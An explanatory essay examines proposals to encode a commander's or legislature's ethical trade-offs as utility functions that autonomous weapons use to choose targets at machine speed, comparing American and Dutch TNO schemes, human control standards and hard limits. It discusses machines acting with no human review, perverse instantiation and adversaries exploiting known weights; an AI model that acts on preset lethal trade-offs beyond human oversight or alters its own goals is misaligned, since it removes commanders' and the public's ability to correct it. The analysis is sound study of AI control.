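# Encoding a commander's ethical judgement in a utility function before an autonomous system acts

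## What it means to give a machine a commander's values in advance

Commanders who use force weigh very different outcomes against each other, such as destroying a target, losing an aircraft or killing a bystander. Some military writers propose that a commander assign numbers to these outcomes before a mission, and that an autonomous system use the numbers to choose its actions during the mission. An autonomous system is a machine that can choose a course of action, and sometimes a target, without a person approving it. A rule that gives every possible outcome such a number is called a utility function. Supporters hope to combine a machine's speed with a person's ethical judgement. Critics doubt that a utility function can preserve that judgement, and some doubt that anyone can write it down at all.

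The American destroyer USS Carney faced this kind of situation. Its crew engaged weapons launched by the Houthis of Yemen 51 times during a deployment that ended in May 2024. The ship's captain told Nieberg (2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*) that, against an anti-ship ballistic missile, the crew had to work out whether it was inbound and within reach, then make sure no sailor was at risk on the open deck. The whole sequence took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds".

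Much of that work is detection and geometry, but some of it involves values. The check for sailors on deck matters only if the crew would act differently to protect them. The choice of weapon also involved a trade-off, because the ship carried a limited number of interceptor missiles, and the crew learned to use its five-inch gun where targets were predictable enough. In nine seconds, nobody can think through how to weigh a sailor's safety against the risk to the ship. A crew that decides well at that pace has mostly settled such questions beforehand, through training and standing orders. The proposal is to settle them even earlier, in explicit numbers, and then let the machine choose. Can a commander make value judgements in advance this way, and are they still the commander's when the machine acts on them?

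### The four steps of a decision

The best-known American statement of the proposal comes from three Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*. They think a life-and-death choice consists of several steps, some of which people can do and others algorithms, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two should make the choice. Their example is a fighter pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles. She first lists her alternatives, which are to attack from close range or from a safer distance with less chance of success. She then lists the possible results, which are the combinations of destroying the missile system or not and surviving or not. Next she estimates how likely each result is under each alternative. Finally, she values the results, which means putting the destroyed missile system, her own life and the lives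 of enemy combatants and bystanders on a single scale.

The number that a result receives on that scale is its utility. The things that the scale takes into account are attributes, and each attribute has a weight, the number that says how much it counts against the others. In the simplest kind of utility function, the utility of an outcome *o* is a weighted sum:

u(o) = w₁x₁(o) + w₂x₂(o) + …

Here x₁(o) is the amount of the first attribute (for instance, bystanders killed) in that outcome, and w₁ is the attribute's weight. The ratio between two weights expresses a value trade-off, which is how much of one valued thing a person would give up for a stated amount of another.

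Since nobody knows in advance which outcome an action will have, the machine compares actions by expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

The machine then takes the action with the highest total. In an invented example, destroying the missile system is worth 100 points and losing the pilot is worth −200. A close attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying the system and a 12 percent chance of losing the pilot. For a long-range attack, the chances are 60 percent and 2 percent. For simplicity, the example treats success and survival as independent.

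| Result | Utility | Probability, close attack | Probability, long-range attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| System destroyed, pilot survives | 100 | 0.792 | 0.588 |
| System destroyed, pilot lost | −100 | 0.108 | 0.012 |
| System intact, pilot survives | 0 | 0.088 | 0.392 |
| System intact, pilot lost | −200 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| **Expected utility** | | **66** | **56** |

The machine attacks from close range. If the commander had set the loss of the pilot at 400 points, the close attack would score 42 and the distant one 52, so the machine would attack from a distance. At 300 points, both attacks would score 54. The alternatives, results and probabilities are the same in each case. By entering a number, the commander decides whether a pilot counts for two missile systems or four, even if he or she has never considered the question.

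DeWees and colleagues would give the first three steps largely to machines, because future combat will present far more than two alternatives and people estimate probabilities badly, especially for chains of events. Valuing the results, they write, should remain "the exclusive domain of human judgment", since it is both an ethical and a military judgement. Their article goes beyond a plan for better staff work by claiming that the human part can go into the utility function in advance, so that the system can act at machine speed, too fast for a person to consider each decision. They supply sample scores for an aircraft carrier and a fighter jet. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have proposed much the same device, which they call a "goal function".

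DeWees and colleagues say that a rational choice in this sense need not be an ethical one, because the calculation serves whatever values a person puts in, good or bad. But valuing the results may not be the only ethical step. If the list of possible results leaves out harm to the family in the next building, that harm will not count, however much weight the commander gives to civilian deaths. DeWees and colleagues partly accept this, since they expect people to help with the assumptions behind the lists and want developers to show that the lists and estimates do not favour "wanton destruction". The division of labour is therefore less clear than the four steps suggest, though the weights are still where a commander's values enter openly.

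### What commanders already settle beforehand

Armed forces already make some decisions in advance. Rules of engagement are orders that state when and how a force may use its weapons. A rule might allow a crew to fire only on aircraft that have shown hostile intent. A statement of commander's intent explains an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about, so that subordinates can improvise when the plan fails. Neither specifies how much an aircraft is worth relative to a bridge, or a soldier relative to a bystander. The people who carry out the orders make those judgements themselves, on the spot. DeWees and colleagues believe that a formal model of the commander's trade-offs would reflect the commander's values better than "even the most carefully crafted rules of engagement or commander's intent". This is so far a conjecture, because they offer no trial or comparison to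 support it.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), also from TNO, distinguishes prior control, in which a person directs the machine before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, in which the person directs it as the problem arises. Prior control leaves more time to think, but the earlier the person decides, the less they know about the situation. With realtime control, they know more but have less time. The paper favours making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping realtime control for late adjustments.

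The difference between a machine that carries out a decision and one that makes it is a matter of degree. Few people would say that a guided torpedo makes a moral decision when it hits the ship its crew aimed at. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship is a harder case, and an uncrewed vessel instructed to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat is harder still. A weapon that runs on a utility function seems to belong at the far end of this range. Its commander has stated only what targets and losses are worth, without picking a target or perhaps even describing one.

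Proportionality is one of two standards that limit what a commander may settle in advance. This rule of war forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive against the expected military advantage. It applies to every attack, whatever the weapon, together with the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. The rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a case from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can call in an air strike, enter the building themselves at greater risk, or withdraw. The legal principles give them little guidance. A utility function would have to contain a number for this trade-off, which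 the law does not provide, and the commander would have to choose it before anyone had seen the building.

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard for how much people must direct a weapon that selects and attacks targets. Van Diggelen and colleagues take it to mean that people make all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to make them properly, while machines may carry out decisions people have already made. Campaigners read it more strictly. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control, whatever the treaty calls it.

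Governments have argued over the standard for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, without settling it. In September 2026 their group of experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the description depends on whether a system *can* identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Under that wording, a lethal weapon that picks targets using a commander's preset numbers would count as autonomous, however carefully the commander had chosen them.

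The experts' report also affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, though Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it, and that references to predictability and ethical considerations had been dropped. Türkiye said in the United Nations transcript that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, which leaves room for values set beforehand. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the experts to keep a measure from an earlier draft that allows only a human to change a system's target and mission parameters. A preset utility function could also satisfy that measure, as long as the machine never altered its own weights. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that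 in November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding one.

### Where there really is no time

The main argument for setting values in advance is speed. DeWees and colleagues warn that China and Russia are using machine learning to decide faster, and that the United States risks a serious disadvantage if it does not keep pace. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons for the military's interest in autonomy: the radio link to a machine may fail or an enemy may jam it, events may move too fast for a remote operator, and there may be more machines than people to steer them. Values set beforehand would help in all three situations, although only the second is strictly about speed.

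Missile defence can leave people too little time to react, so the US Navy builds its last-ditch ship defences for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times", according to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025). Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, who heads the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, expects drone swarms large enough to overwhelm present defences soon. He wants systems that identify a threat and then select the right interceptor on their own, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025). People can also make mistakes under such conditions. The American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 fighter, according to TWZ's *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers*.

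Cyber defence is the other strong case. A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That interval fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. It is projected to fall below an hour by the end of 2026 and below a minute by 2028. If attackers reach that pace, a defender who waits for a person to approve each repair will often be too late.

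The same essay limits its argument, holding that people add real value in planning, intelligence analysis and logistics and should keep making those decisions. Its harder example is a person reviewing a list of targets drawn up by an AI system. If the reviewer checks everything afresh, the system has saved little time, and if not, the reviewer's purpose is unclear. But the problem there is workload and attention, not the urgency of an incoming missile, because many targets on such a list will still be there in an hour. Surveillance also leaves time for a person to decide. The Dutch navy is testing uncrewed boats and drones that shadow a ship on command, and the officer in charge insists that a person is always part of the decision chain, according to Digi24's *Cum folosește marina olandeză tehnologia pentru a-și transforma sistemele de apărare maritimă*, which relays a report in The Guardian.

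Slowness is sometimes valuable in itself. *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a September 2026 opinion piece from the Lowy Institute, retells a thought experiment by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that fire automatically on any Soviet ship that crosses the blockade line. The threat might deter Moscow if Moscow believed it. But Moscow might think it was a bluff, or a weapon might fire by accident, and then nobody would have had the chance to step back.

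The tasks with the least time are often those where the values are easiest to settle. Repairing a network seldom puts lives at risk. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun fires by itself only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where, as van Diggelen and colleagues note, falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify. A commander hardly needs a finely graded utility function for that. The proposal matters most when a decision must be made in seconds and bystanders are at risk, as when a battery must choose which drones to shoot down over a town and where the wreckage will land. Gainey's plans suggest that there will be more such cases. But DeWees and colleagues recommend their method far more broadly, at every level of command up to the strategic. At the higher levels, the case for expressing values as numbers has to rest on something other than speed, such as clearer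 accountability.

People who accept that machines will make some choices too quickly for anyone to review still disagree about what to give the machine beforehand. DeWees and colleagues would give it the commander's trade-offs as numbers. A rival school would give it hard limits that it may not break whatever the gain, and would keep it out of places where those limits are not enough. Others hold that the right judgement depends so much on the situation that nobody can state it fully until the situation arises. The dispute is largely about whether anyone can measure a commander's values precisely and consistently, and how badly a machine goes wrong when the numbers are slightly off. It is also about how well preset numbers have worked in actual wars, and whether a decision a commander made days earlier, about a situation nobody had yet seen, is still that commander's own.

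## The case for writing the trade-offs down as numbers

An order that sends people into danger for an objective implies a trade-off, even if nobody states it. A commander who sends two aircraft against a radar station has in effect decided that the station is worth the risk to their crews. Supporters of explicit utility functions argue that nobody can use force without making such judgements, so commanders may as well make them openly, where others can examine them.

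DeWees and colleagues present this as a way to resolve a deadlock in the debate over autonomous weapons. One side holds that algorithms must make life-and-death choices because people cannot keep pace. The other holds that people must make them, because a force that gives up the choice loses its moral standing. DeWees and colleagues take both worries seriously and think both can be met if the commander is left only the task of assigning values to results. They argue that a commander who keeps this task still controls the ethics of the decision, even while doing less and less of the rest.

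DeWees and colleagues want numbers because a machine that compares thousands of courses of action needs a value for each possible result. They see no reason for pilots, who do not calculate expected utilities in the cockpit, to start doing so. If no commander supplies a value for a lost aircraft, a default setting or a programmer's guess will probably imply one anyway.

### Two fighters for a carrier

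In an example from DeWees and colleagues, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 points to losing a fighter jet. She can check whether these numbers match her values by comparing two outcomes with the same score. Destroying one carrier without loss scores 1,000, and so does destroying two carriers and losing two fighters (2 × 1,000 − 2 × 500). If the numbers match her values, she should not care which outcome she gets, and this exchange is her indifference point. If she strongly prefers one, she has to change the numbers, or the machine will make choices that she would reject.

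Only the ratio matters in this test, so scores of 10 and −5 would lead to the same choices. The commander commits herself to the judgement that a second carrier is worth the loss of two fighters and no more. The sample numbers look odd because a large carrier holds dozens of aircraft and a crew of thousands, and many commanders would give up far more than two fighters to sink one. Others might hesitate over the thousands of sailors, whose lives the 1,000 points must already take into account. But the numbers are only an example, and a commander who rejected them would be using the test as intended. If she would give up ten fighters for the second carrier but not eleven, she could lower the penalty for losing a fighter to 100 points and ask herself the next question.

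The test assumes that the second carrier counts as much as the first, and likewise for fighters, which may be wrong. If the enemy has only two carriers, sinking the second might be worth much more than sinking the first, and a commander with three fighters left will guard them more closely than one with sixty. A more complicated utility function can allow for this, but then a single ratio no longer describes the commander's values, and she has to answer many more questions.

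Once the numbers are in place, the system can use them to make choices that the commander has never seen. This illustration extends the example but is not from the article. Two fighters can attack a carrier from close range or from a distance. The close attack has a 0.9 chance of destroying the carrier and loses 0.6 fighters on average. The distant attack has a 0.6 chance and loses 0.1 fighters on average.

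EU(close) = 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 500 = 600

EU(distant) = 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = 550

The machine attacks from close range. This gains 0.3 of a carrier more than the distant attack, worth 300 points, but loses an extra half a fighter. The machine will therefore choose the close attack as long as the commander values a fighter at less than 600 points. Her figure of 500 is not far below that. Before the mission, her staff can calculate this threshold and ask her whether she is sure that a fighter is worth 500 and not 650. They could not do this with an order to press the attack "where the risk is acceptable". This seems to be the best argument for numbers, and it does not depend on machine speed.

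This approach depends on commanders taking part. DeWees and colleagues want developers to help commanders refine their numbers by showing them realistic hypothetical choices, and want commanders to insist on being able to adjust the values themselves. They expect commanders and troops to go back to the tools they already trust, such as slide decks for decisions, if the interface is awkward.

### Responsibility for a recorded number

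DeWees and colleagues also think that recording values keeps decision-makers ethically responsible for their trade-offs, as long as someone can trace each trade-off back to the person who made it. They expect future commanders to document these decisions, for instance by stating that a mission carries a 12 percent chance of killing the pilot and that the target justifies the risk. They would require any system that selects targets or matches weapons to targets to show who is accountable. An inquiry into a strike could then look up how much weight the machine gave to bystanders and who chose that weight, which at present it might have to reconstruct from testimony.

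DeWees and colleagues call the task of putting numbers on these trade-offs "unenviable" and warn that the scheme will collapse if commanders are unaware of the ethical burden or unwilling to bear it. Either the machines will then have no explicit trade-offs to work with, or the institution will compromise itself by letting the trade-offs stay hidden in the machines' software. The second outcome seems more likely, because it requires no one to do anything. DeWees and colleagues propose educating officers in decision science, which the Air Force had begun to offer to its two- and three-star generals. Officers would learn to value results and to recognise common biases, such as persisting with a failing effort because of what has already been invested in it, or taking more risk because the same choice is described differently.

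DeWees and colleagues' sample statement about the 12 percent risk concerns one mission whose odds the commander already knows, so it is not quite an example of setting values in advance. It also reveals little about her values in general. If success is certain and nothing else is at stake, her statement implies that the target is worth at least 12 percent of what the pilot's life is worth, so that the life counts for at most about eight such targets. A machine could not infer from this whether she would accept a 15 percent risk, or 12 percent for a lesser target. A utility function written before the mission has to cover all those cases. The clearest case of an accountable number is therefore one in which the commander is judging an actual mission. DeWees and colleagues assert that control and responsibility can also go into the function beforehand, but they give no separate argument for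 this.

### Numbers against orders

Their boldest claim, which is untested, is that numbers would reflect a leader's values better than her orders do. They add that a formal model would give subordinates more freedom, since people who know exactly what she would accept can act without asking her. The carrier illustration shows how numbers might do better. Suppose the commander has ordered her squadrons to destroy the carrier while avoiding unnecessary losses. One squadron leader attacks from close range and another from a distance, and each can say that he followed the order. The order doesn't specify whether losing half a fighter to destroy an extra 0.3 of a carrier counts as a necessary loss, whereas the numbers do, and they are the same for every squadron.

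Rules with fixed thresholds have a different weakness: they can misrepresent the commander's values. A rule against any attack that loses more than half a fighter on average would forbid the close attack on the carrier but allow an attack on a patrol boat with an average loss of 0.4 fighters. If the commander's values resemble the sample numbers, both results contradict those values.

The comparison changes when the function leaves out something that matters. Suppose the operation is meant to keep the carrier out of a strait, and the enemy starts towing it home with engine trouble. A subordinate who has read the statement of intent can see little reason left to attack, but the function still assigns 1,000 points to sinking the ship. Someone could have added an attribute for the carrier's ability to reach the strait, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. Statements of intent exist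 for situations nobody has planned for, and in those situations they probably reflect a leader better than a list of weights does. The claim that weights do better is more plausible for recurring choices, where the same few things are at stake each time and only the amounts vary.

Governments and senior military authorities use rules of engagement to constrain a commander, so it is also odd to judge the rules by how well they express her values. A model of her own trade-offs cannot replace that constraint. One premise of the argument, that a machine cannot work from a written order, was reasonable in 2021 but is weaker now that a language model can. The language model would still have to set the relative value of fighters and carriers itself, which the commander was supposed to decide.

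A trial would not be hard to design. Commanders could decide a set of scenarios in private. Researchers could then calculate predictions from each commander's weights and compare their accuracy with that of predictions made by subordinates who had read only her orders. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim remains a reasonable guess about routine decisions.

### TNO's division of powers

At TNO, the idea grew out of the more general problem of how to instruct any autonomous machine. In *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx (2018) argue that nobody can write a procedure for every failure and situation, because there are too many combinations of circumstances and actions. For example, twenty yes-or-no facts can combine into more than a million situations. A weighted sum of those facts needs only twenty weights, if each fact counts the same regardless of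 the others. The paper therefore proposes a new role for people, which is to supply goal functions that give the utility of every possible outcome. The machine would then work out what to do. These functions can contain rules and constraints as well as moral values.

In 2019 Elands, Huizing and colleagues applied this to the armed forces in the Dutch journal *Militaire Spectator*. They argue, among other things, that human control is already weaker than its defenders suppose. People lower in the chain of command have to interpret the rules of engagement, sometimes under severe time pressure. Forces rarely quantify how actions contribute to a mission's goal, so they measure effort instead, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped. Software already helps to estimate collateral damage, and its designers have decided which information is relevant and how to measure uncertainty. With so many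 people and programs involved, hardly anyone can see how an outcome came about or who was responsible for it.

They consider a machine's decision good if it matches what qualified people would decide in the same situation with enough time and information. They doubt that rules alone can meet this standard, because rules do not cover everything and sometimes conflict, and then only a trade-off can decide. They are open to combining a goal function with a few hard-coded "red lines". They compare a goal function to the instructions for a self-driving car that has to weigh its passenger's comfort and travel time against safety and the environment.

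The main difference from the American version is that the legislature, not the commander, sets the ethical weights. It writes an ethical goal function, which contains the laws of war and society's values and should preferably apply to every kind of operation. For a particular mission, the government and the military authorities add strategic goals and rules of engagement. The commander then writes a mission goal function that complies with all of these. Engineers build and test a machine that pursues the functions, but have no say in the goals. If something goes wrong, the courts decide who is accountable, using explanations from the commander, the manufacturer and the system itself. Elands and colleagues think this puts moral questions before the people entitled to settle them and spares commanders a burden that can make them over-cautious.

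How the two functions fit together is less clear. Elands and colleagues require the commander's function to comply with the legislature's, but they give no formula for compliance. This gap matters because only the ratios between values count in a utility function. Suppose the legislature sets the death of a bystander at −1,000 points. If the commander may give a bridge any value he likes, he can set it at 50,000, and the machine will then accept up to 50 deaths to destroy it. To control the trade-off, the legislature would also have to limit the values given to targets, which would draw lawmakers into judgements about military advantage that depend on the campaign. Otherwise, it would have to cap civilian harm regardless of the target's value, which amounts to a hard limit.

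As an exception, if a mission begins before the legislature has supplied an ethical goal function, the commander may write the ethical part himself, under time pressure if necessary, and the legislature evaluates his choices. Until a parliament writes such a function, every mission would fall under this exception, and the Dutch scheme would work much like the American one.

Elands and colleagues would have each nation publish its ethical goal function so that the public, campaign groups, allies and judges could inspect it. Democracies publish their laws, and a number that sets how a state weighs civilian lives seems at least as important. But an enemy could also read it. In a later TNO chapter, *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024) mention the risk that an opponent will anticipate an AI system's predictable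 behaviour. An opponent who knew how many bystanders would make a machine hold its fire could make sure that many were present. Keeping the mission function secret would help only a little, because the part about bystanders would still be public.

Elands and colleagues respond to the fear of "killer robots" that pursue their own aims by saying that the machine must never change its goal function. They suggest that secure technologies such as blockchain could also keep people from tampering with it. But they want people to revise the function regularly as society and technology change. In many existing systems, the aims are embedded in the manufacturer's code, where they are hard to find and harder to update. A separate goal function would let the legislature change the aims without rebuilding the machine.

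### Scoring the route as well as the result

The utility functions discussed so far score outcomes. The Dutch version scores transitions, where a transition is the whole step from one state of the world to another by way of an action. The reasons come from augmented utilitarianism, a framework that Aliman and Kester (2019) developed in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, largely to prevent "perverse instantiation", where a machine fulfils its instructions in a way that nobody wanted. Despite its name, the framework is a method for working out what a society should want a utility-maximising machine to do, not a theory of what is right.

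Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, write the function as

Uₓ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world before the action, a is the action, s′ is the state afterwards, and x is the person who judges. An ordinary utilitarian function would be U(s′), which depends only on the final state. The argument for including the other terms relies on a psychological theory called dyadic morality, which holds that people find an act more immoral the more they see it as an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. If people do judge this way, a function that ignores who acted and what they did will sometimes contradict their judgements, and a hostile party could search for those cases.

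Suppose an autonomous system destroys a missile launcher beside a village, and afterwards one villager is dead. A fragment of the system's missile may have killed him, or the launcher's crew may have shot him before the attack. If the description of the final state s′ records only the launcher's condition and the number of dead, U(s′) must give both cases the same score. A function of the whole transition from s to s′ can count the death only in the first case, because in the second the villager was already dead in s. The law makes a similar distinction, since proportionality concerns the harm an attack can be expected to cause.

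The machine can still choose by expected utility, and the two versions differ less than their notation suggests. DeWees and colleagues could add "bystanders killed by our own fire" to their list of attributes. Any function of s, a and s′ can become a function of outcomes, as long as the description of the outcome includes how it came about. The advantage of the Dutch notation is that designers are less likely to leave this out than they are with a plain list of results.

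The small x causes more trouble. In its full form, the value of a transition depends on the judging person's bodily feelings, surroundings and memories, all of which change. Aliman and Kester admit that people could never score every transition this way, so they propose an approximation. The members of a society first agree on a list of measurable factors and on some later test of whether the function has served them well. Each member then divides a total weight of one among the factors he or she cares about, and the function adds up everyone's scores:

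U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Cᵢ is a group of related factors, wᵢⁿ is the weight that person n gives it, and fᵢⁿ describes how that person's concern grows with the amount. The concern may grow in proportion, level off, or accelerate. Legal rules can enter as constraints, and a panel of experts, for example from the legislature, could represent the whole population. Because opinions change, the society would repeat the process at intervals, as it does with elections.

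Adding up panel members' scores can produce a trade-off that none of them holds. Suppose a panel has two members who measure harm in the same way. One gives bystanders a weight of 0.8 and the force's own losses 0.2, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Adding their scores weights bystanders against own losses 60 to 40, which neither member believes is right. Laws often result from this kind of compromise, and people still obey them. But combining scores this way makes the Dutch ethical goal function different in kind from the American one, which is supposed to express what a particular officer thinks.

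### The average or the worst case

A machine that has the value and probability of each result still needs a rule for combining them. Elands and colleagues mention two. The machine can choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average, or the action whose worst possible result is least bad. To compare these rules in the carrier illustration, suppose each of the two fighters has a 30 percent chance of being lost in the close attack and a 5 percent chance in the distant one, which matches the average losses given earlier. In either attack, the worst case is that the carrier survives and both fighters are lost.

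| Option | Average score | Worst possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Close attack | 600 | −1,000 |
| Distant attack | 550 | −1,000 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 |

The same weights can produce opposite decisions, depending on whether the machine chooses by the average outcome or the worst case. Here, a machine that uses the average attacks from close range, while one that uses the worst case does not attack, even if the chance of losing both fighters is one in a million. The worst-case method does not always lead to inaction, because doing nothing when a ship is under attack also has a terrible worst case.

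How cautious to be is therefore also a value judgement, and the weights do not include it. Elands and colleagues do not say who should make it. If it counts as part of the machine's problem-solving method, it falls to the engineers, although the scheme was meant to keep such questions away from them. DeWees and colleagues use the average and argue that it gives the best results in the long run. That is a good reason for decisions that a force makes hundreds of times. But when a commander may face a decision only once in a war, bad luck has no chance to even out, and she might reasonably want more caution.

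### Approval and machine speed

Under the 2019 scheme, the machine explains its chosen course of action to the commander, who can approve or veto it before the machine acts. He can also ask beforehand what his goal function would lead the machine to do in hypothetical situations, and he can abort the mission if the machine performs badly. These safeguards make the proposal more reassuring, but one of the main reasons for it is that some decisions must be made very quickly, and a crew with nine seconds to stop a missile cannot read an explanation and consider a veto.

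The two can be reconciled if the commander approves a plan rather than individual actions. He might approve the defence of a convoy until morning and leave each shot to the machine. No person would judge any particular shot, so for fast decisions the only human values involved would be those in the goal function, as in the original American scheme.

The scheme may also discourage people from using the control they do have. According to Elands and colleagues, anyone who intervenes against the machine's plans will be accountable for disregarding limits set by the legislature or military authorities, and may have to justify himself to judicial authorities. This would deter an officer who wanted to override the machine for bad reasons, but also one who had noticed something the machine had missed and had a few seconds to decide whether to risk an investigation.

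Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), researchers at TNO, address the problem of speed in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*. They think systems with a "human in the loop" may work best for many missions. But in cases such as saturation attacks, in which an enemy launches more weapons at once than defenders can handle, nobody could realistically control each response. For these cases they describe systems with a "human before the loop", in which people would put their values into a mathematical "harm model" beforehand. They see this as a trade-off between the risk of using a machine whose values are incomplete and the risk of harm from not using it.

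In the example, a commander is defending a United Nations compound in a country at civil war. Villagers are fleeing towards it from insurgents when dozens of small drones armed with grenades appear on the radar. Shooting down a drone above the refugees could kill some of them, so she sends up a drone of her own to see which targets are safe to engage. Then she loses the drone's view. She can keep shooting and risk hitting the refugees, cease fire and let the drones attack the compound, or switch the defences to fully automatic. In automatic mode, the defences still receive her drone's data and will not fire at anything above people, but they are less accurate than a skilled operator. She chooses automatic, and it works for a while. Later, refugees report that the insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village, and she has to decide whether to send her drone there instead.

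This is a fair case for acting on values set beforehand, because a machine with imperfect values and good information may do better than a person who cannot see the situation. But Elands and colleagues say the human operator must take over if the goal function and the machine's model of the world do not cover the situation. In the example, the commander handed over control because she had lost sight of the refugees. If the machine then met something unforeseen, she would have to take over again and would be left with the two options she had just rejected.

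### TNO's work since 2019

The 2019 article listed four main advantages: public scrutiny of the values, a clean separation of ends from means, an easy way to measure whether a mission is succeeding, and responsibility for ethics at the proper level. It acknowledged that its claims still needed validation and announced choice experiments for the following year, to be followed by tests of whole systems. The later publications are more cautious about what a goal function can do and give it a smaller role.

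In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) describe machine-readable models of morality as heuristics that could always turn out to be wrong and so need regular updating. They still separate ends from means, but they now accept rules and other formats alongside utility functions. For high-stakes uses, they reject conventional utility functions that score only outcomes. They also concede that such models usually assume the options are known in advance, whereas people facing a moral problem often think of new ones.

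Views on who should choose the values have also changed. The 2023 position paper makes the legislator explicitly responsible for specifying them, but gives the practical work to a team assembled for each system and setting. The team could include legal experts, legislators, ethicists, military users, engineers and non-governmental organisations, all with a mandate to decide. A formal body, probably the government, would choose the members. Elands and colleagues note that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should. Van Diggelen and colleagues would also include representatives of civilians, to help identify conflicts between values. For example, a robot that decides to search a house for terrorists sacrifices the residents' privacy for the community's safety.

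By 2024 the goal function had become one method among many. Heijnen and colleagues list 15 methods and functions for keeping military AI responsible through a cycle of governance, design, development and operation, including restrictions on where a system may operate, training for soldiers, and a fence around the machine's workplace. They illustrate the ethical goal function with a self-driving car and define the term broadly enough to include systems of logical rules. They warn that no single method guarantees ethical behaviour. Their main military example concerns rapid-fire guns that protect a base against car bombs. To keep the guns under control, they rely on weapon reviews, well-designed controls, training and the study of incidents, not a goal function. They were still working out the goal-function method for realistic cases.

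The experimental work has mostly concerned cars. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) study how automated vehicles could make decisions that match society's values, and later choice experiments in the same line of research also dealt with traffic. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems*, an undated web page about its research programme, mentions defence as a possible use but takes driving as its example. It suggests that a moral model would let a car calculate the right behaviour in "every imaginable situation", a much more confident claim than the 2022 chapter makes. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications*, also undated, describes teams of people and AI systems in which people bear the final responsibility, but it does not mention goal functions.

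None of these publications reports a trial of a military system running on a goal function, so the 2019 claims about war are still largely untested. Success with cars would show that researchers can build such functions and that people can agree on weights for a familiar setting. It would be weaker evidence about war, where an enemy tries to exploit the function and someone has to decide how many lives a military advantage is worth.

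### Whose numbers

| | DeWees and colleagues, 2021 | Elands and colleagues, 2019 | Elands and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the ethical weights | The commander | The legislature | A team of stakeholders, with the legislator responsible |
| Who values the military goals | The commander | The commander, within goals and limits from above | The same team |
| What receives a score | Outcomes | Transitions | Depends on the "harm model", if the team chooses one |
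| Human role once the mission begins | None needed at machine speed | Approve, veto or abort | Take over if the model does not cover the situation |

The disagreement about who should set the numbers is partly about whether the weight of a bystander's life may differ from one commander to the next. The American proposal allows this, so two officers in the same war could choose different weights, and people in one valley would then be safer than people in the next. That already happens when officers interpret vague orders differently, but here the difference would be on record and the state would have accepted it. A legislature could set one weight for everyone, but commanders know far better what a particular bridge is worth on a particular day. Splitting the work as Elands and colleagues suggest uses both strengths, although someone still has to decide how much a bridge counts relative to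 a life.

A more recent proposal, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), lets an autonomous system derive the weights from data. In its synthetic test case, a weapon scores each possible engagement on force protection, which stands for the military advantage, and on proportionality. A person may supply starting weights, but if nobody does, the data and the formula determine the trade-off between protecting soldiers and sparing civilians. An inquiry could then find the weights in the machine's records, but it would not find a commander or legislature that had chosen them.

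## The case for hard limits instead of weights

However much weight a commander gives to a bystander's life, a valuable enough target will outweigh it. A machine could then accept 50 deaths to destroy a bridge more valuable than any target the commander may have imagined when setting the weight. A hard limit prevents this trade-off. A machine forbidden to damage a hospital will leave it standing whether the gun battery next door is worth 100 points or a million.

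Limits have practical advantages too. An officer who reads "do not fire outside the mission area" knows what the machine will not do, whereas the effect of a weight of 0.3 depends on all the other weights. A tester can put a target outside the area and see whether the machine fires. If the machine fires outside the area in war, a court can decide whether the limit was broken. With a goal function, the court would have to decide whether a penalty of, for example, 1,000 points for a death was too low. Elands and colleagues, who prefer goal functions, granted in 2019 that rules of engagement are transparent and that people can generally tell when someone has broken them.

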